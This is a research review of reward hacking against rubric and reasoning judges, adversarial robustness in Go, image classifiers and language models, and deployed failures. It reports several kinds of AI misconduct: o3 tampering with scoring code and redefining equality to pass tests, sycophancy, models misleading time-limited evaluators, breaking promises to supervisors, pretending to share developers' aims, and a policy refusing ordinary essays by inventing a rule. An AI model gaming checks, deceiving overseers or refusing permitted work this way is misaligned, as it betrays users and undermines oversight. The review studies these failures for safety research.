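Reinforcement learning against a rubric judge can produce the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each policy's answers on separate benchmarks.

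On HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the stronger judge's score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score was more than 21 points below its peak by step 600. Both judges applied the same rubrics, so the growing gap suggests misreading by GPT-4o-mini, provided that the stronger judge's own errors did not change much during training.

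Mahmoud and colleagues examined what such misreadings look like. They used a language model to sort 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three reference models rejected:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated.
- In 29%, the answer contained something related to what the criterion asked for, but not the thing itself.

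The strong verifier made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, with nearly the same mix of types. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the score with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the score with the strong verifier was still rising at the end of training.

The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the reference models' reward peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

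Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in a judge so that they would know what the policy was exploiting. In each run, the judge gave a bonus for one feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy started exploiting the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to start sooner when the feature was more common in good answers early in training. In the other two runs, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to learn to exploit it. This fits the idea of reachable robustness, since a fault does no harm until the optimizer reaches it.

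The planted faults also made the policy learn less. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earns reward at every step. Late in training, this raised the scores given by the stronger judge by up to 7 points. But peak scores hardly changed, and quality still declined afterwards. On the science benchmark, the largest policy lost 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with more than 21 without dropout. Like Adv-RM, dropout mainly reduced the damage from training for too long.

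Human evaluations show that training on rubrics can also bring real improvement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of their assessments. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blinded test in which non-expert annotators preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%. Language-model judges preferred the trained policy more often, on 63.3% of prompts. These tests compare a trained model with its starting point, so they cannot show whether quality peaked earlier in training.

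### Whether reasoning makes a judge robust

Reasoning usually helps judges on fixed tests. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points for less than twice the compute. It also made verdicts more consistent when the researchers added irrelevant information, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, reasoning raised consistency from 74% to 83%.

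In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test by training policies against such judges. A gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, either directly or after reasoning, and then trained three policies against these judges.

Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning eventually got worse according to the gold judge. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but did not stop the decline either. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, even though the smaller reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less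 than the 14-billion-parameter judge did.

The outputs were still terrible. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one policy refused, invented a platform rule against such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and it did something similar in all of them. The gold judge kept approving even after they rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 as judge preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

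The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reasoning judges trained on the scores alone led to the usual decline. The most likely explanation is that copying the reasoning made the judges imitate the gold judge more closely, blind spots included. By the gold judge's standard, reasoning had solved the problem, but any attentive reader would see that it had not. But in Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing study, judges that answered directly usually gave a higher peak gold score than reasoning judges, so reasoning does not reliably help even by a gold judge's standard.

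Reasoning can also make a judge easier to fool. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B accepted fewer master keys (50.9% instead of 66.8%), but Qwen2.5-7B accepted far more (40.4% instead of 12.6%). In *SLMJury* (2026), one small judge that reasoned at length lost 12 points of accuracy when told to be strict, because it began to reject correct answers.

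The steps a judge takes before relying on a response may matter more than how long it reasons. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the ones it accepted. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy, measured against the known solutions, stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before, so the policy had not merely learned one model's quirks. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen.

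Telling the judge to solve the problem and then compare answers did not help, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, the figure fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in view. A judge that works independently and accepts only a matching answer can be fooled only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems.

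If the judge can solve 93% of the problems, for example, it accepts at most 7% of the wrong answers. Using this procedure as the training reward also prevented the policy from learning to produce convincing errors. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem, and the problem needs an answer that can be matched, so the procedure can't be used to grade essays.

Reasoning about a response therefore seems to increase the training needed to exploit a judge, without making the judge robust. Liu, Yu and colleagues' policies found their most effective strategy after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. Independent reasoning offers stronger protection, but for a narrower range of tasks.

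### When the rubric rewards the wrong things

Even if a judge applies a rubric without error, its scores will still reflect the rubric's faults. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, some criteria rewarded including something, and training with the strong verifier raised the share of these that were met from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for criteria that check correctness or penalize unwanted content.

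Rubrics can also miss what makes expert work good. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared sections of academic papers written by experts with versions written by leading language models. Standard judges scored the models' versions higher, and rubrics written by a language model did so every time. After the researchers adjusted the rubrics on a training set of expert writing, the rubrics scored the experts' versions higher on new papers. This is good evidence that the original rubrics were flawed, but scoring human authors higher does not prove that the new ones measure quality in general.

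*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) likewise found that human-written rubrics trained better policies than synthetic ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric before training. It simulates how a policy would exploit the rubric and adds criteria to detect the resulting defects.

*Eat Your Precision* changes the reward instead. A judge divides each response into sentences and decides which are both correct and necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit to share among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns little. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that pass both tests, and recall, R, is the usual rubric score. With equal weights, the reward is

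2PR / (P + R).

Padding a response lowers its score, because the loss in precision outweighs the gain in recall. A response with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.44, while one with 0.7 on both scores 0.7.

With the ordinary rubric reward, the trained policy beat the original model in only 10.6% of medical comparisons. The new reward raised this to 68.0%, while recall stayed similar and answers were less than half as long. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. GPT-5.4 judged overall quality without a rubric, so these results depend on its judgment. The new reward also requires the training judge to decide which sentences are necessary, and the candidate judges agreed only moderately with stronger models on this.

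## Whether robustness can keep up with stronger optimization

Researchers have tested most of these repairs against fairly small policies. A judge that withstands one policy may not withstand a more capable one, so robustness is a lasting remedy only if it keeps up with optimization. The longest records of attack and defence come from Go programs and image classifiers. More recently, researchers have measured how the balance between attack and defence in language models shifts as both use more compute.

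### Superhuman Go programs

Go should be an easy case for robustness. The best programs play far better than any person, each turn allows a limited set of moves, and programs learn by playing opponents that are trying to beat them. The rules also determine unambiguously who won.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, nevertheless found ways to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule, further training produced the "cyclic attack", in which the adversary prepares to capture a large ring-shaped group of stones and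 KataGo fails to defend it.

The cyclic adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It loses to amateurs, so it wins only by exploiting KataGo's mistakes. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had been starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. In the table, "deep search"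 means 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 92% of games to one adversary; a newer version lost 56% to another, even with deep search |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 90% of games, and 42% with deep search |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary | Lost 78% of games with deep search |

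The adversary that won 92% of games needed only 8% as much compute as the program it beat. Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, and people found the variants about equally easy to counter. One quite different attack led KataGo to give away two stones in a way that brought a dead group back to life.

These results make it seem unlikely that a judge can be made robust once and then left alone. But defending against a known attack took little compute, and in the nine-round experiment the search for attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence. Letting the defended program search more deeply also stopped some attacks. One adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

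Defending the judge takes few resources, which favors Greenblatt's proposal to keep retraining it. However, variants of earlier exploits have repeatedly succeeded, so Gleave may be right to worry that each correction covers little beyond the exploit that prompted it.

### A decade of robust image classifiers

In the standard test on CIFAR-10, an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy in 2017, under the attacks of the time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.7%. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a more recent comparison, reached 75.3%. Ordinary classifiers get more than 99% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right.

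Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, called this very limited progress for more than 9,000 papers in ten years. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Carlini changed one character in the code used to test a recent defence, and the defended model's accuracy under attack fell to 5%. Carlini thought text might be easier to defend than images because it has far fewer possible inputs, but that it would be much harder to tell whether a text defence had worked.

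Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more compute would close the gap. They trained over 200 combinations of networks and datasets and fitted scaling laws to the results. With training images of perfect quality, one of these laws has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss under attack, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms, but E remains however large the network and dataset become. Converted into accuracy, the law predicts a plateau near 90%. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

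The plateau was close to the human limit on the same test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 as invalid because the original object was no longer clearly recognizable, and some of these clearly showed something else.

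Without the invalid images, the network scored 79.5% and people scored an estimated 96.5%. The gap is about 17 points whether or not those images are included, so bad labels make perfect accuracy impossible but don't explain why networks trail people. The human estimate is based on only three people, all involved in the research.

Bartoldson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that the attacks used in adversarial training create invalid images, so some of the training labels are probably wrong.

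Robustness also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones on four standard tests. On unaltered images, the robust models' average accuracy was 7.7 to 29.5 points below that of the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from the robust models' weaker network designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 3.5 to 17.5 points.

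A judge that made this many more mistakes on ordinary outputs could easily do more harm than good. But the trade-off may be much milder for judges. Adversarial training barely changed the benchmark accuracy of Bukharin and colleagues' reward models, and it lowered the accuracy of Tamber and colleagues' models by less than half a point. Even in Go, playing well on average doesn't fundamentally conflict with resisting attacks, because a perfect player would do both.

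### Attack and defence in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how the balance between attack and defense changes with compute. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers and attacked them by adding short strings of tokens to the input. Two of the six classification tasks used human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, so those classifiers closely resembled reward models.

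Larger models were not reliably more robust unless they had been trained for it. Adversarial training worked quickly, and on several tasks five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. But attackers could recover by spending more. The relation between the two sides' compute can be written roughly as

attack compute needed = k · (compute spent on adversarial training)^s.

Howe and colleagues measured this relation on spam detection for a 2% attack success rate and found that s was below 1 at every model size, which means the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender would have to quadruple the compute used for adversarial training to double the compute the attacker needs.

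However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more resources than defending it. The trend is encouraging for robust judges, but this prediction extrapolates well beyond the models tested.

Protection also depended on the form of attack. Models trained against attack strings at the end of the input gained some protection against strings placed shortly before the end, especially the larger models. No model was reliably protected against strings at the beginning. Tamber and colleagues likewise found that reward models' protection against one attack carried over unevenly to others.

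The newer *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that model size helps most against compute-intensive attacks. Gradient-based attacks needed 20 times as much compute to make a 7-billion-parameter model comply with half of a set of harmful requests as they did for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Attacks using ready-made prompt templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Part of each increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model.

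A defender can also use more compute when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer, without training them against adversarial attacks. The attacks' success rate often fell towards zero on tasks with a clear right answer, such as answering a question from a web page into which the researchers had inserted misleading instructions.

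Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the policy. Zaremba and colleagues compare their models to judges in a legal system, who may apply the law more reliably with more time to think but cannot close its loopholes. Their comparison closely matches the distinction between judge error and target error.

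The gains against human attackers were also modest. Human attackers needed an average of 22.6 attempts to break o1-preview at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 11.0 at its lowest. That difference may deter a person, but it is a small obstacle for a training run that makes millions of attempts.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models, but made models less robust if attackers could see the reasoning. A policy in training usually receives only the judge's score, so longer reasoning should make a judge less robust mainly when developers also show the policy the judge's written explanation. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, which suggests combining it with adversarial training instead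 of replacing that training.

### How training differs from an attack

A policy can make far more attempts than most attackers. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the judge scores eight answers to each of 500 prompts at every step, or 4 million answers in total. If the starting policy produces a certain exploit once in a million answers, the exploit has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in that many answers. If it produces the exploit once in a trillion answers, the chance is about 1 in 250,000. Training can raise these odds by rewarding partial versions of the exploit.

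A reward model also helps the policy by giving it a smooth quantity to increase. Carlini points out that automated attacks on language models are difficult partly because success is hard to express as such a quantity. The reward model usually stays fixed for a while too, as KataGo did while the adversary trained against it. The policy normally cannot see the judge's weights, but this is weak protection, since KataGo's adversaries succeeded without seeing KataGo's weights.

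The policy's starting point helps the judge. A language model starts out writing mostly sensible text, and a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from that, whereas the cyclic adversary started as a random network and could play absurd moves. Many strings that would fool the judge are so improbable that the policy will never write them. An exploit also has to work on many prompts to raise the average reward much. Howe and colleagues' attackers could search for a separate string for each input, so their success rates may overstate the danger from a policy. Master keys such as "Solution" are a worrying exception, because they work on almost any question and the policy is fairly likely to write them.

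The policy also does not need to find the worst possible input, which makes exploitation easier but tends to limit the damage. Bukharin and colleagues' overtrained policies, for example, rarely wrote anything that counted as a serious attack.

Developers can also stop training, inspect the outputs and retrain the judge, whereas a company with a public product cannot make outside attackers wait. This is a large advantage as long as people can recognize the exploits.

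Some of these protections weaken as policies improve. A more capable model is more likely to write a subtle, persuasive error from the start, so staying close to sensible text rules out fewer exploits. People will also miss more of the exploits the policy finds.

### Whether repairs can ever be complete

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when repeated repair would be enough. Suppose that there are N possible attacks, that testing finds each unrepaired attack with probability at least ε per round, and that every repair works and lasts. The probability that any attack remains after t rounds is then at most

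N(1 − ε)^t.

If there are a million possible attacks and each round of testing has a 1% chance of finding any given one, about 1,840 rounds give 99% confidence that none remains. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks, so even a very large set is manageable if testing can find every attack in it.

The guarantee is weaker if new attacks keep becoming possible. Each attack is eventually repaired, but at any given time another may still work. A judge faces this situation if each stronger policy can write outputs that earlier policies could not. The guarantee's assumptions are also hard to meet, because testing may have almost no chance of finding an exploit that evaluators do not recognize, and retraining on new exploits can undo earlier repairs.

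In March 2023, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. FAR.AI expected transformative AI to bring much more money for robustness research and to automate some of the work. But it thought the problem might never be solved, because better AI would also help attackers.

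In 2023, FAR.AI cited cryptography as a reason for hope. For decades, codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its key was too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice as far as FAR.AI knew. Defenders of AI systems might likewise find a method that is hard to discover but extremely hard to break.

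Adversarial training does not yet appear to give defenders the kind of advantage that encryption does. Adding one bit to a good cipher's key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the defender. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, doubling the compute used for defence less than doubled the compute an attacker needed. FAR.AI researchers led both that study and the later work on Go. Together, the results give the 2023 forecast mixed support. The failed Go defences fit its pessimistic near-term outlook, but the balance shifts toward the defender in larger language models, which gives some reason to expect a solution eventually.

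FAR.AI also counted the problem as "solved" as long as nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could always trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade. A judge could meet this standard and still reward padding or flattery, so a judge robust enough to prevent ordinary overoptimization is probably less likely than these odds suggest.

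## What reward failures in deployed and frontier models show

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the judge, the policy and the measure of success, but failures in real models are not limited to such setups. A failure counts as judge error if careful evaluators would have marked the output down, and as target error if they would have approved it. Companies notice and publish only some of their failures, so we cannot tell from the cases below how common each kind is.

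### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fairly clear case of judge error. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and later models mentioned goblins and other creatures even more often. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward signal meant to encourage this personality's playful style gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same problem.

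OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Responses containing the words also got into the data for fine-tuning later models. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which needed an instruction to limit its mentions of goblins. Correcting a judge does not correct models that have already learned from it, which is a mild version of the lasting damage Gleave worried about.

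Nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to keep mentioning goblins, but evaluators might have missed the habit. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The harm came from repetition across responses, which a judge cannot detect if it scores one response at a time.

### Rewarding what users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

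According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. This early assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

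OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

A perfectly robust model of users' clicks would not have prevented this sycophancy. Users did reward the agreeable answers, so the model didn't have to fool a learned judge. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so this was target error, meaning that the users' verdicts differed from what the designers wanted.

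A user's click may be less considered than what expert testers would say after a long conversation. If the testers' verdict is the reference, the thumbs signal contains judge error. Whether or not it counts as judge error, developers have to ask different people or ask them a different question. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

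Researchers had already found signs of this problem in the comparisons used to train reward models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted which response people had preferred 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful responses.

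Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a truthful explanation 45% of the time. Crowd-workers usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. Collecting more comparisons would still leave some of the reward model's error, because people do not always prefer the truthful answer.

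The researchers also told a model to flatter the user and picked the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers picked by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. So a better judge would help a great deal. But the ideal judge corrects the crowd-workers' mistakes as well as the reward model's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from fixing the reward model's own mistakes.

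Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. With ordinary prompts, best-of-32 sampling against the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds the team measured, while reinforcement learning increased two of them.

Newer work attributes less sycophancy to human preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three sets of comparisons were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Much of it was already present after pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers, and training on preferences often added little. Repairing the judge would not remove the sycophancy a model had learned in those earlier stages.

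### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

If training makes a model more persuasive, evaluators may become worse at judging it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring the reward used in training, the verdicts of human evaluators with a time limit, and correctness. These correspond closely to J, H and V, respectively.

In the first task, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The team trained one policy against a reward model built for this task and another against one trained on general chat preferences. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. The table compares verdicts before and after reinforcement learning. The false positive rate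 is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's answers, and in programming they spent slightly longer on them. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code, and its wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

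The programming result looks mainly like target error if the reward is judged against the student evaluators' verdicts. The training reward was 1 for any program that passed the two easiest tests for a problem, which imitated how the students checked programs. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one student and another, and the policy learned to satisfy both the reward and the students. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, answers became more accurate and false positives increased much less.

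But "careful inspection" could also mean inspection without a time limit, which is how people produced the correct answers to the reading questions. If those people are the reference, the timed evaluators and the reward models trained to imitate them both make judge errors. Slower, more expensive labels could correct those errors, but only as long as people with enough time can find the right answer.

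In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute that paper's evidence. They found that the reward models in its reading experiment never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, so training could reward little except a convincing style.

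Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time using complete passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. Missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result.

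They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two settings. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The reading results therefore provide little evidence about training with a properly informed judge. The programming results are more reliable, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

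### Passing tests without solving the task

Models can exploit programming tests too, even though these tests run the code and check the result exactly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how OpenAI's o3 did this. Asked to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step needed to measure its speed. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that its answer always counted as equal to the correct one.

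METR found such exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. They were over 43 times as common on a second set, possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. On one task in that set, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR's scores were not used to train o3, but METR considers the behavior evidence that o3 had learned to cheat on similar tasks in training.

METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics routine matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so ignorance of what users want does not explain these exploits. Instructions did not help much either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, on which o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference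 is only three runs and may be chance.

Any programmer who read this code would reject it, so these are judge errors, even though the judge contains no neural network. The earlier definitions of robustness do not cover them, because the notation J(y) assumes that an output cannot change the function that scores it, and o3's programs changed that function. To fix this, developers have to isolate the scoring code from the program it tests, since training a judge on adversarial examples would not prevent the tampering.

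Exploiting tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) summarizes a study of production training that Anthropic published in November 2025. A model that learned to exploit its coding tasks could become more broadly misaligned, and in some tests it engaged in sabotage or pretended to share its developers' aims. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. Greenblatt had expected the damage from a period of exploitation to be mostly innocuous, and the study is evidence that it can be more serious.

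### Learning to please the grader

A model can also give the right answers because it has learned to look for whatever its judge rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and calls the judge a grader. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that shares the developers' aims, so the team had to put the two motives in conflict to tell them apart.

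They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version of these documents, the grader rewards a certain feature, such as double quotation marks in code, and the developers want the opposite. The other version reverses the two. The basic measure is

gap = (rate of the feature when the grader favors it) − (rate when the developers favor it).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the user's. The conflict between them matters because a model that learned only about the grader's preferences might treat them as a guide to what users like, and follow them for that reason.

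The team applied this method to versions from four stages of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The versions' choices among users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

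Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents swapped those preferences. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

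The late version resembles the child who cares only about what his mother would rate as working hard. A more robust judge would not by itself change this, because a judge scores what a model does and not why. Suppose that two policies are equally likely to write each output for every training prompt:

π₁(y|x) = π₂(y|x) for all x and y.

The two policies then have the same expected score under any judge J, including one that measures the intended value perfectly. The score therefore gives training no basis for favoring the policy with the better motive, and the two may behave differently once nobody is grading them or once they come to believe that the grader rewards something else.

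A robust judge would still remove one advantage of reward-seeking. If the grader rewards cheating on 50 of 1,000 training tasks, a model that always does what the grader rewards scores well on all 1,000, while a model that follows the developers' wishes scores well on only 950. With a perfect grader, both would score well on all 1,000.

Experiments with deliberately exploitable tests suggest that this advantage matters. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The o3 results do not show how much of the trend came from exploitable graders, and they come from a single training run and mostly from short programming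 tasks.

A judge that reads a model's reasoning might tell the motives apart, since graders were mentioned in about 30% of the o3 versions' transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. But METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

### What better checkers can fix

Several of these cases fit the view that the judge's vulnerability is to blame. Hendrycks and colleagues did not limit robustness to small changes in an input, and a scoring program is not robust if the model being tested can rewrite it. METR's recommendation to patch the scoring function when a monitor finds an exploit, instead of punishing the model, also fits this view.

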